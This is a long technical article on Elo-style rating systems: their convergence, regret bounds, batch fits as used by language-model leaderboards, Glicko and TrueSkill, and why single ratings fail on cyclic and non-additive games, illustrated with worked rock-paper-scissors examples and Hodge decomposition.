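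Even in the long run, a player's average rating doesn't exactly equal their true strength, because the curve that links ratings to scores is not a straight line. However, if each player's rating has stopped drifting, the average predicted score over a player's games equals the average actual score, because the average rating change must be zero.

One way to reduce the noise is to average each player's rating over time, leaving out an initial period. For games that fit the Bradley–Terry model, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) prove in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that, with a suitably small step, these averages approach the true strengths almost as fast as the best known methods that use all the games at once. If the pairings mix the players well, the number of games needed per player grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of players. Ratings need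 many more games if the pool consists of groups that rarely meet, because information spreads slowly between them. The proof covers a version of Elo that keeps ratings within a fixed limit, but in the experiments, ratings stayed within reasonable bounds without the limit when the step was small.

All these results assume that the players' strengths are constant. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (Zanetti, 2026) extends the analysis to changing strengths and shows that Elo ratings can follow them if the strengths change slowly enough.

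### A guarantee that needs no true model

Tang and colleagues use the link with gradient descent to obtain a different kind of result, which makes no assumption about where the results come from. It compares Elo's forecasts, each made before its game, with the forecasts of the best fixed ratings that someone could choose after seeing all the results. The difference between the two total log losses is the regret. For $N$ players and $T$ games, the average regret per game is at most

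$$C\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Four times as many games among the same players halve the bound.

Because the loss is convex, a gradient step after a game in which Elo did worse than the best fixed ratings moves the current ratings towards them, apart from a small overshoot. The greater Elo's excess loss in that game, the more the distance between the two sets of ratings shrinks. That distance can't fall below zero, so only a limited amount of excess loss can accumulate. This reasoning works for any sequence of results, including one chosen to make the forecasts fail.

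For a constant step size, the same argument gives

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \eta$$

where $D$ is the distance between the starting ratings and the best fixed ones. The first term fades as the games accumulate, but the second remains. With K = 20 it allows a permanent excess of up to 0.115 per game. The bound with $\sqrt{N/T}$ requires steps that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of games so far, so it doesn't cover federations that keep K constant.

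The bound is also loose. Tang and colleagues observed that ratings stayed within about 870 points of the average, which gives a $C$ of about 21 in the general theorem. The bound then falls below 0.69, the loss from predicting every game as a coin flip, only after each player has played nearly 1900 games. Actual regret can be far smaller, and Tang and colleagues see low regret as one reason why Elo forecasts real games well. But low regret ensures good forecasts only if the best fixed ratings also forecast well, which they do not in a cyclic game.

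### One game at a time or all at once

An online method such as Elo processes games one at a time, and its final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 with K = 20, play 20 games, and win 10 each. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, A finishes at about 1466 and B at 1534. Reversing the order swaps their ratings. A batch fit, which computes the ratings from all games at once, gives the two players equal ratings in either order.

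If B improved halfway through, Elo correctly puts B ahead. If both players were equally strong throughout and the order was luck, the 68-point gap is an error.

For human players, the order of games often carries information. Tang and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for about 185,000 online chess players from 11.6 million games played in 2014, then repeated the calculation 100 times with the games in random order. The ratings from the true order differed clearly from the shuffled ones (p = 0.01). If neither the players nor the way they were paired had changed during the year, the true order should have produced ratings similar to those from the shuffled orders.

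A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between games, so the order of its results carries no information about its strength. This is the main reason leaderboards for language models moved to batch fits. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, replaced online Elo with a batch fit of the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023.

With this many games, a batch fit is much more precise than Elo. The Chatbot Arena data that Tang and colleagues used contain about 1.5 million comparisons among 129 models, or about 23,000 per model. If the rating model fits and the opponents are of similar strength, a batch fit to that many games has a typical error of about 2 points. Elo with K = 20 would still have a typical error of 42 points, about the same as a batch fit to 70 games, because older games gradually lose their influence on the rating. Even with K = 4,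 the error would be about 19 points.

A batch fit also makes it easier to calculate margins of error. The usual method is to draw a new set of games at random from the record, allowing repeats, and refit the ratings. After a hundred or more rounds, the spread of each model's ratings shows how much they depend on luck in the votes. But a batch fit gives old games as much weight as new ones, so its ratings adjust slowly if a company changes the model behind a name.

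### Glicko and TrueSkill

A constant K treats all ratings as equally reliable. Mark Glickman's Glicko system stores a second number for each player, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. A large deviation leads to large steps. The deviation shrinks with each game and grows when the player is inactive.

Suppose a newcomer with a deviation of 350 beats an established player with a deviation of 50, and both are rated 1500. Under the update formula that Tang and colleagues give, the newcomer gains about 175 points, as if K were 350, and the established player loses about 5, as if K were 10. The established player loses so little partly because a result against a newcomer of unknown strength is weak evidence about anyone else's strength. After the game, the newcomer's deviation falls to about 248, so the next step is smaller.

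Glicko therefore partly avoids the trade-off between noise and lag. New players reach a sensible rating quickly, while established players' ratings stay steady. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) explains that the later Glicko-2 system adds a third number, volatility, which controls how rapidly a player's strength can change.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, also represents its estimate of each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. It forecasts results with the normal curve instead of the logistic one. After a game between two players, their means move in opposite directions, in proportion to the squares of their standard deviations. If one player's standard deviation is five times the opponent's, that player's mean moves 25 times as far. TrueSkill can also rate members of teams and players in games with more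 than two sides.

Both systems still represent skill as one number, and the extra numbers describe how much is known about a player. These change the size of the steps and make forecasts more cautious when ratings are uncertain, but the player with the higher rating is always the favourite, so neither system can represent the softened rock-paper-scissors.

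## What does Elo do with rock-paper-scissors?

In the softened rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats its victim 75% of the time, ratings that named all three favourites correctly would have to satisfy

$$r_{\text{Rock}} > r_{\text{Scissors}} > r_{\text{Paper}} > r_{\text{Rock}}$$

Rock's rating would then be higher than itself, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't depend on the logistic curve, the K-factor or how the ratings were calculated, so it applies to every system that favours the higher of two single numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger condition that holds for all models based on rating differences. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Scissors would therefore have to beat Rock at least 75% of the time, but it wins only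 25%.

Elo fails on longer cycles for the same reason. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) call a game fully cyclic if the players can be ordered so that each is the favourite against the next, and the last is the favourite against the first. Any set of ratings must be wrong about at least one of those favourites. With three players and three different ratings, either one or two of the favourites are right. Rating Scissors highest, Paper second and Rock lowest gives the right favourite in every game except Rock against Scissors, while the reverse order gives the right favourite only in that game.

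Giving each player several skill scores doesn't help if the forecast combines them with fixed weights. Suppose players have separate scores for attack, defence and stamina, and the forecast depends on the difference in 0.5 × attack + 0.3 × defence + 0.2 × stamina. Each player's weighted sum is a single number that stays the same against every opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any such system reduces to ordinary Elo.

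If the weights change from game to game, cycles become possible. Suppose one of three judges, chosen at random, decides each game. From best to worst, the first ranks Scissors, Paper, Rock; the second, Paper, Rock, Scissors; and the third, Rock, Scissors, Paper. Each judge is consistent, yet Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, and Rock beats Scissors, each with two judges out of three.

### From three games to the resting point

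Suppose all three players start at 1500 with K = 32, and each beats its usual victim once:

| Game | Winner's expected score | Points moved | Paper | Rock | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1500.0 | 1500.0 | 1500.0 |
| Paper beats Rock | 0.50 | 16.0 | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| Rock beats Scissors | 0.48 | 16.7 | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| Scissors beats Paper | 0.45 | 17.5 | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

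After the three games, every rating is within two points of where it began. Paper finishes slightly behind because it gained 16 points in an even game and then lost 17.5 as the favourite. This difference comes only from the order of the games.

Over many games, the results between two players also don't keep their ratings apart for long. If all pairs meet equally often, each player averages 75% against one opponent and 25% against the other, which is 50% overall. Equal ratings also predict 50%, so they are an equilibrium, and Elo has only one. At these ratings, Paper gains an average of 8 points per game against Rock and loses an average of 8 per game against Scissors.

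If Paper gets 100 points ahead of the other two by luck, its expected score against each of them rises to 0.64. Its actual average score is still 0.50, so it loses an average of about 4.5 points per game at first, and less as its lead shrinks.

Elo ratings settle around the same three equal values both in strict rock-paper-scissors, where the favourite in each pairing always wins, and in a game between three evenly matched players. The ratings also fluctuate by about the same amount, because a game between equally rated players moves each rating by K/2 whoever wins. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell these games apart.

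### What the 50% forecasts cost

At the resting point, Elo forecasts 50% for every game and has a log loss of 0.693. A forecaster who knows the matchups gives each favourite 75% and has an average loss of

$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 = 0.562$$

Over 100 typical games, the difference of 0.131 per game means that the informed forecaster assigns the actual results nearly half a million times the probability that Elo does. Someone who knew the matchups could also bet on each favourite at the even odds Elo implies and make an average profit of 50 pence per pound staked.

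The cost depends on how strong the cycle is:

| Favourite's true chance in each game | Elo's forecast | Elo's log loss | Log loss with known matchups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no cycle) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 100% (strict game) | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

No other choice of ratings would do better. Putting Scissors at 1600, Paper at 1500 and Rock at 1400 gives the right favourite in two of the three pairings, but the average loss rises to 0.773. Elo would give Rock only a 24% chance against Scissors, although Rock wins 75% of the time, and this error outweighs the improvement in the other two pairings. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the general rule that maximum likelihood converges to the closest transitive approximation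 when the true game doesn't fit the model. For a balanced circle, that approximation gives each player a 50% chance in every game.

In the strict game, a short calculation shows why. In terms of Bradley–Terry strengths, the probability of one full round of the usual results is

$$\frac{\pi_P}{\pi_P+\pi_R} \times \frac{\pi_S}{\pi_S+\pi_P} \times \frac{\pi_R}{\pi_R+\pi_S} \le \frac{1}{8}$$

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the three denominators multiply to at least $8\,\pi_P\pi_R\pi_S$. The numerators multiply to $\pi_P\pi_R\pi_S$, so the product of the three fractions is at most 1/8, the same as for three coin flips. Han and colleagues use an equivalent argument for circles of any length. They also show that if some pairs in the circle play up to $c$ times as many games as others, the average loss is at least $0.693/c$.

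Under the Elo model, twenty full rounds of strict rock-paper-scissors have a probability of at most 1 in 8²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸, whatever the players' strengths. Such results would be overwhelming evidence against the model, but a reader could not detect the problem from the fitted ratings alone.

When Elo updates after every game, its predictions are slightly worse than giving each player a 50% chance, because the ratings keep moving. With K = 32, the gap between two of the three players is typically about 75 points, so Elo gives one of them about a 61% chance of winning, but the favorite is random. This raises the average log loss from 0.69 to about 0.72.

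*Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (Lin and Wu, 2025) shows the effect of such accidental gaps by testing rating systems on 100,000 simulated games of strict rock-paper-scissors. Both sides chose their moves at random, so about a third of the games were draws between identical moves. A system scored a point for identifying the stronger side, or for correctly treating the sides as equal. Elo was 73.6% accurate with K = 16 and 60.2% accurate with K = 0.1, while methods that also learn which moves counter which were 100% accurate.

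The larger K probably wasn't better. Elo's accuracy apparently depended on how small, accidental rating differences ranked the three moves. Elo always predicts the draws between identical moves correctly, and when the three ratings differ, it gets one or two of the other three pairings right, for an accuracy of about 56% or 78%. Lin and Wu averaged five runs, each trained and tested on a different split of the games. Four runs at 78% and one at 56% average 73.3%, and the reverse averages 60.0%, which closely matches both results.

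### Adding a weak player

Elo can still separate the three cyclic players from someone who is worse than all of them. Suppose a fourth player, Novice, joins the softened game and loses to each of the others 90% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often and the average rating is 1500, the resting point is:

| Player | Average result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 63% | 1595 |
| Paper | 63% | 1595 |
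| Scissors | 63% | 1595 |
| Novice | 10% | 1214 |

The 382-point gap corresponds to a 90% chance of winning, so Elo's forecasts for Novice's games are exactly right. Its forecasts for games among the other three are still 50%.

Three of the six pairings involve Novice, and the other three form the cycle. Over all six, Elo's average log loss is 0.509, compared with 0.693 for coin flips and 0.444 for a forecaster who knows the true win probabilities for every matchup. Elo therefore still achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over coin flips.

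### Are equal ratings a failure?

Balduzzi and colleagues call Elo "meaningless" in cyclic games because it has "no predictive power" there. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, make the same point about predictive power, using rock-paper-scissors as their example. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, list the equal ratings and 50% forecasts among Elo's known deficiencies.

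Hamilton and colleagues object that Balduzzi and colleagues never precisely define what it means for Elo to fail. If a rating is meant to summarise average results, equal ratings are correct here, because Rock, Paper and Scissors each win half their games. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) relates ranking players by average results to the Borda count, a voting rule that here adds up each player's wins against all the others.

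It is also hard to see what other ranking would be fair. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, note that no meaningful distinct skill levels exist in a cyclic game. Balduzzi and colleagues accept equal scores themselves when they test their own method, Nash averaging, on a circle in which each favourite wins 99% of the time. Nash averaging gives all three players the same score, and they write that it "correctly reports no agent is better than the rest". (Their case for preferring it to Elo rests partly on what happens when someone adds a copy of a player.)

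The two views mostly apply to different situations. If Paper's next opponent is equally likely to be Rock or Scissors, 50% is the right forecast. If the opponent is known to be Rock, the right forecast is 75%, but Elo cannot use that information. The equal ratings would mislead an organiser who wanted close games, since every possible pairing is lopsided.

The ratings therefore have "no predictive power" for games within a balanced circle, but calling them "meaningless" is an overstatement. They still give the right average results and accurate forecasts for games against Novice.

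Elo's ratings are harder to defend when the cycle is lopsided, because they are no longer equal. Suppose Paper beats Rock 90% of the time, while Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors only 60% of the time. Paper has the best average result and Rock the worst, so Elo settles with Paper about 72 points above Scissors and Scissors about 72 above Rock. This order matches the averages, but in two of the three pairings the lower-rated option wins more often.

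*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which Rock beats Scissors by a larger margin than Paper beats Rock or Scissors beats Paper. Ranking the moves by average result puts Rock first. Marris and colleagues argue that players would avoid a move as vulnerable as Scissors, so big wins against it should count for less. Their method rates all three moves equally because, in their words, "no strategy can be said to be better than another".

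Average results also depend on the schedule. Hamilton and colleagues count it as a success that Elo has a single resting point even in a cyclic game, but as a failure that this point changes with how often each pair meets. If Paper meets Rock more often than it meets Scissors, its rating rises above 1500 even though it plays no better.

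## Which games can a single rating describe exactly?

Elo ratings can reproduce a win matrix exactly only if the game is additive, and there is a way to check this without calculating any ratings. Let $L_{ij}$ be the log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$, so that $L_{ji} = -L_{ij}$. As Balduzzi and colleagues show, ratings that give every win probability correctly exist if and only if

$$L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki} = 0$$

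for every three players $i$, $j$ and $k$. The left-hand side is the triangle sum, the total of the log-odds on a trip from $i$ to $j$ to $k$ and back to $i$. The condition only makes sense if every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because a certain win has infinite log-odds.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. If A beats C 90% of the time, the triangle sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0, and ratings can fit the game. The sum is 1.10 if A beats C only 75% of the time, and −0.75 if A beats C 95% of the time. In the softened rock-paper-scissors, the sum from Paper to Rock to Scissors and back to Paper is 3.30.

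*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this condition to one in currency markets. If a pound buys 1.30 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, a pound must buy 195 yen. At any other rate, a trader could make money by exchanging the three currencies in a circle. When no such profit is possible, all the exchange rates follow from one value per currency, just as all the odds in an additive game follow from one strength per player. In the softened rock-paper-scissors, the odds are 3 to 1 at every step round the circle, so a trader exchanging currencies at those rates would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much money after one lap.

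### Proof of the triangle condition

One direction is immediate. If ratings fit the game, each log-odds is a difference between two log-strengths, and the triangle sum is

$$(s_i - s_j) + (s_j - s_k) + (s_k - s_i) = 0$$

For the other direction, suppose every triangle sum is zero. Choose any player, say player 1, and give each player $i$ the log-strength $s_i = L_{i1}$, the log-odds of beating player 1. Player 1 gets $s_1 = 0$. For any two other players, the triangle with player 1 gives

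$$L_{ij} + L_{j1} + L_{1i} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad L_{ij} = L_{i1} - L_{j1} = s_i - s_j$$

These log-strengths therefore reproduce every matchup, including those that don't involve player 1.

The second half of the proof uses only triangles that contain player 1. With ten players there are 120 triangles, but it is enough to check the 36 that contain one chosen player. If the sums around those 36 are zero, so are the sums around the other 84.

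The number 36 is also the number of ways in which a ten-player game can depart from the model. With $n$ players there are $n(n-1)/2$ matchups but only $n-1$ independent rating differences, which leaves $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ numbers that ratings cannot adjust:

| Players | Matchups | Rating differences | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
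| 129 | 8256 | 128 | 8128 |

Ratings can always describe two players exactly, since some rating gap matches any win probability. The last row has as many players as there were language models in the Chatbot Arena data described earlier. Ratings could describe all of those matchups exactly only if the win probabilities satisfied 8128 independent conditions.

Triangle sums estimated from real results would not be exactly zero even if the game were additive. If three evenly matched players play 100 games per pair, chance gives each estimated log-odds a standard error of 0.2 and the triangle sum a standard error of about 0.35. A sum of 0.3 is therefore no evidence against the model, while a sum of 3.30 from that many games is very unlikely to be due to chance.

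When some pairs of players never meet, the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of games, however long, and not only around triangles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 75% of the time, but A never plays C and B never plays D. No three players have all played each other, so there is no triangle to check, yet no ratings fit these results. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six players in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not.

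### Splitting a game into two parts

When a game is not additive, it is still possible to separate what ratings can describe from what they cannot. Jiang and colleagues do this with the Hodge decomposition, a theorem from geometry that becomes fairly simple for a table of log-odds. If every pair has log-odds, there is exactly one way to write the table as

$$L_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j c_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every player } i$$

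apart from the usual freedom to add a constant to all the ratings. The first part consists of rating differences. The second part, $c_{ij}$, circulates: whatever advantage a player has over some opponents in this part, the player gives back to others.

To find the ratings, set their average to zero and add up player $i$'s log-odds against everyone, counting a game against oneself as 0. The circulating terms cancel and the other players' ratings sum to $-s_i$, which leaves

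$$s_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j L_{ij}$$

So the rating is the player's average log-odds. This formula determines the ratings and therefore the remainder, so the split is unique. Balduzzi and colleagues also give the remainder $c_{ij}$ as the sum of $L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki}$ over all third players $k$, divided by $n$. If all these triangle sums are zero, every $c_{ij}$ is zero and the rating differences give the log-odds exactly.

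For example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.847, 0.847 and 0.405. A's average is (0.847 − 0.405)/3 = 0.147, B's is 0 and C's is −0.147. The split is:

| Pairing | True win rate | Log-odds | Part from ratings | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B against C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
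| C against A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

A is rated 26 Elo points above B and 51 above C. These ratings predict that A will win 57% of its games against C, but C actually wins 60% of them. A is rated higher than C because its 70% win rate against B outweighs its narrower losing record against C.

With three players, the circulating part is the same in every pairing because only one number is left over, but it can vary when there are more players. When Novice joins the softened rock-paper-scissors, the ratings are the same as Elo's, and the circulating part is 1.10 in each pairing among Rock, Paper and Scissors and zero in Novice's pairings.

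Jiang and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with food. People's preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. A ranking of all six would then reliably order the two groups, but not the foods within each group.

### How much of a game circulates

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the full log-odds. In the example above, the squared log-odds of the three pairings total 1.60. The ratings contribute 0.13 of this, or 8%, and the circulating part contributes the other 1.47.

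Therefore, no other ratings come closer to the log-odds in total squared error. *The Network HHD* (2020) measures intransitivity by the size of the circulating part, because this size equals the distance from the game to the nearest one that ratings fit perfectly. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting this size alongside any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability".

The measure needs some care, because a game can have a circulating part without having any circle of favourites. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, the game is transitive. The average log-odds are 0.73, 0 and −0.73, and the split is:

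| Pairing | Log-odds | Part from ratings | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| B against C | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| C against A | −1.10 | −1.46 | 0.37 |

The circulating part makes up about 11% of the total square. It reduces A's advantage over C from 1.46 to 1.10 but does not reverse it. Three players can beat each other in a circle only if the circulating part is larger than every rating gap it opposes. This happens in the 70–70–60 game, where A's rating lead over C is 0.295 and the circulating part is 0.700.

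Some terminology hides the distinction between transitivity and additivity. *The Network HHD* calls the part made of rating differences "perfectly transitive", and Balduzzi and colleagues call it the "transitive component", but both mean that it is additive.

### Why Elo settles somewhere slightly different

Balduzzi and colleagues write that Elo is "essentially, a uniform average in logit space", meaning an average of log-odds. This is exact for additive games but approximate for others. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals their actual total, and scores are not a linear function of log-odds.

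In the 70–70–60 game, A's total score is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, B's is 1.0 and C's is 0.9. By symmetry, Elo settles at log-strengths $s$, 0 and $-s$, where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2s}} = 1.1$$

The solution is about 0.134, compared with 0.147 from the Hodge decomposition. Elo therefore puts A 23 points above B instead of 26. The difference is small because the curve is nearly straight when games are close.

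Elo and average log-odds can rank two players in opposite orders when some games are lopsided. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. B has the higher total score, 1.50 to 1.39, and Elo settles with B about 35 points above A. The average log-odds put A about 92 points above B, because a 99% win rate has log-odds of 4.60 and a 90% win rate has log-odds of 2.20.

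Elo orders the players better here, since B usually beats A. Average log-odds are also sensitive to single results when win rates are extreme. If A's record against C came from 100 games, changing one win to a loss would reduce A's win rate from 99% to 98% and lower A's rating by 41 points. A perfect record would make the rating infinite.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* points out that when the data are wins and losses, a Bradley–Terry fit may not recover the rating part of the game, even if the schedule is complete and balanced. Its model instead estimates the ratings and the circulating part together.

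### Transitive but not additive

A game that fails the triangle condition may still have a clear order of favourites, but Elo sometimes gets that order wrong, as well as the percentages. Bertrand and colleagues show this with a family of three-player games. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so player 1 is the favourite against both opponents and player 2 is the favourite against player 3.

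The earlier game with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, where Elo ranked player 2 first, belongs to this family.

Since Elo orders players by average win rate when all pairs meet equally often, a short calculation gives every case in which this happens. Player 1's two win rates add up to $2\gamma$. Player 2's add up to $(1-\gamma) + \delta$. Elo therefore puts player 2 first when

$$1 - \gamma + \delta > 2\gamma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta > 3\gamma - 1$$

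If γ is 55%, the threshold is 65%, so Elo gets the order wrong even if player 2 beats player 3 only 70% of the time. If γ is two thirds or more, the threshold is at least 100%, so Elo always gets the order right. If we plot all combinations of γ and δ between 50% and 100%, Elo gets the order wrong in one sixth of the area.

Ranking the players by average log-odds does not help. Player 2 then comes first when δ's odds exceed the cube of γ's odds, which happens even more often:

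| Player 1's win rate against both (γ) | Elo puts player 2 first if δ is above | Average log-odds put player 2 first if δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 53% |
| 55% | 65% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% | 77% |
| 65% | 95% | 86% |
| 70% | never | 93% |

No game in the family is additive. Player 1's two results cancel in the triangle sum, which leaves the log-odds of δ whatever γ is. Elo therefore gets at least one forecast wrong in every game, but it still puts the players in the right order in five sixths of the games.

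Whether the remaining sixth counts as a failure depends on what the ratings are for. In these games player 2 would usually finish ahead of player 1 in a long round-robin tournament, so Elo's order agrees with the league table. Bertrand and colleagues count it as a failure because anyone who uses the ratings to forecast a game between players 1 and 2 will pick the wrong favourite.

### Strong and weak transitivity

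Statisticians distinguish several degrees of transitivity, which help explain when Elo ranks players correctly. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two win rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of them.

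"Stochastic" means that the definitions concern win probabilities rather than single results. Weak stochastic transitivity is the ordinary kind, which requires only a consistent order of favourites. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition, mentioned earlier, that every model based on rating differences must satisfy.

Tang and colleagues instead call a game strongly transitive if players can be ordered so that a higher player does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. The two definitions are equivalent unless some games are exactly even. Their definition is the condition given earlier under which average win rates rank players correctly, so Elo ranks players correctly in strongly transitive games with equal pairings.

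Neither weak nor moderate transitivity guarantees that Elo will order the players correctly, as the 55–55–95 game shows. The game is moderately transitive because player 1 beats player 3 55% of the time, which equals the smaller of the other two win rates, yet Elo still gets the order wrong. It isn't strongly transitive, because player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time.

Strong transitivity guarantees that Elo ranks the players in the right order, but Elo can also get the order right without it. For example, if γ is 60% and δ is 70%, player 2 again does better than player 1 against player 3, but Elo still ranks player 1 first because δ is below the 80% threshold.

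The triangle sum connects all these conditions. If $L_{AB}$ and $L_{BC}$ are both at least zero, then

$$L_{AC} = L_{AB} + L_{BC} - \text{triangle sum}$$

so each degree of transitivity sets an upper limit on the triangle sum. The table shows the limits for a game in which A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The last two columns apply to games with any number of players.

| Condition | A's win rate against C | Triangle sum | Elo's forecasts exact? | Elo's order guaranteed, with equal pairings? |
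|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | exactly 90% | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | at least 80% | at most 0.85 | Not in general | Yes |
| Moderate | at least 70% | at most 1.39 | Not in general | No |
| Weak | at least 50% | at most 2.23 | Not in general | No |

Additivity, unlike the three degrees of transitivity, depends on which curve converts rating gaps into probabilities. Given A's win rate against B and B's against C, the normal curve gives a slightly different win rate for A against C than the logistic curve does.

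Elo's forecasts can be poor even when strong transitivity guarantees that it ranks the players correctly. Tang and colleagues simulate a game with a strict order of players, in which the better player wins 60% of the time however far apart the two are. With ten players, and each pair playing equally often, Elo ranks all ten correctly. But rating gaps add up along the order, so Elo gives the better of two neighbours about a 52% chance of winning and the best player about a 68% chance against the worst.

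## Does a player's rating depend on who plays whom?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that all pairs of players meet equally often, but few real schedules work that way. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all games that players $i$ and $j$ play against each other. These shares make up the pairing distribution. The resting point is then the set of ratings for which

$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,(P_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}) = 0 \quad \text{for every player } i$$

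so each forecast error counts in proportion to how often the pair meets.

Hamilton and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one resting point if the win probabilities and the pairing distribution stay fixed and the schedule connects all the players. This holds whether or not the game fits the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that, unless the game is additive, different pairing distributions can lead to different resting points. The same players, with the same chances against each other, can then end up with different ratings.

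A schedule connects the players if a chain of opponents links every pair of players. The results also assume that no win is certain.

### Why each schedule has one resting point

If the ratings are extremely spread out, at least one pair that meets must have a rating gap much larger than its results justify, because the schedule connects everyone. The average update narrows that gap. Hamilton and colleagues show that when the ratings are far enough from the centre, the expected change of the whole list points back inwards. They apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here, that point is a list of ratings whose expected change is zero.

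They use a geometric argument to show that only one such list exists, but the convexity of the log loss gives a shorter proof. A resting point is a lowest point of the expected loss. Moving from one list of ratings to another changes the gap between at least one pair that meets, unless every rating shifts by the same amount. That pair's loss curves strictly upwards along the way, so the total can't have two lowest points.

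### Chains of opponents

The dependence on pairings is clearest when a schedule has no closed loops. Such a schedule connects $n$ players with only $n-1$ pairings. Elo has the same number of independent rating differences, so it can match the log-odds of every pairing exactly. The rating gap between two players who don't meet is the sum of the gaps along the chain of opponents between them.

In the softened rock-paper-scissors, suppose only Paper–Rock and Rock–Scissors games take place. Paper beats Rock 75% of the time, so it settles 191 points above Rock, and Rock settles 191 above Scissors in the same way. Paper is then 382 points above Scissors, and Elo gives it a 90% chance of winning a game that it actually wins 25% of the time. Leaving out a different pairing puts a different player on top:

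| Pairing left out | Paper | Rock | Scissors | Elo's forecast for the missing game | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper–Scissors | +191 | 0 | −191 | Paper wins 90% | 25% |
| Rock–Paper | −191 | +191 | 0 | Rock wins 90% | 25% |
| Scissors–Rock | 0 | −191 | +191 | Scissors wins 90% | 25% |

In each row, the forecasts are exactly right for all the games played, so comparing them with the results would reveal no problem. If Paper and Scissors started playing each other under the first schedule, Elo's average log loss for their games would initially be 1.75, much worse than the 0.69 from giving each player a 50% chance.

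Hamilton and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. If a game is not additive, some pair of players is joined by two chains of matchups whose log-odds add up to different totals. One schedule can contain the first chain and another the second, so the gap between the two players' ratings settles at a different value under each schedule. With three players, the difference between the two totals is the triangle sum. Paper's direct record against Scissors gives a rating gap of −191 points, while the chain through Rock gives +382, a difference of 573 points, or 3.30 in log-odds.

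Schedules without loops are extreme cases, but the resting point moves smoothly as the pairing distribution changes. If Paper and Scissors meet a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, Paper settles about 281 points above Scissors. If they meet half as often, Paper's lead is 88 points, and if they meet twice as often, Paper settles about 70 points below Scissors.

Paper's rating holds steady only if the points it gains against Rock equal, on average, the points it loses against Scissors, and the same kind of balance must hold for the other two players. With three players, the forecast error for each pair is therefore inversely proportional to how often that pair meets. When Paper meets Scissors a tenth as often as it meets Rock, Elo's forecast for Paper is wrong by 58 percentage points against Scissors and by about 6 against Rock.

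Hamilton and colleagues call the set of all possible resting points the "Elotope" of a game. For an additive game it is a single point, and it grows as the circulating part of the log-odds grows. This leads them to a measure of intransitivity,

$$I = \frac{1 + \text{size of the circulating part}}{1 + \text{size of the part from ratings}}$$

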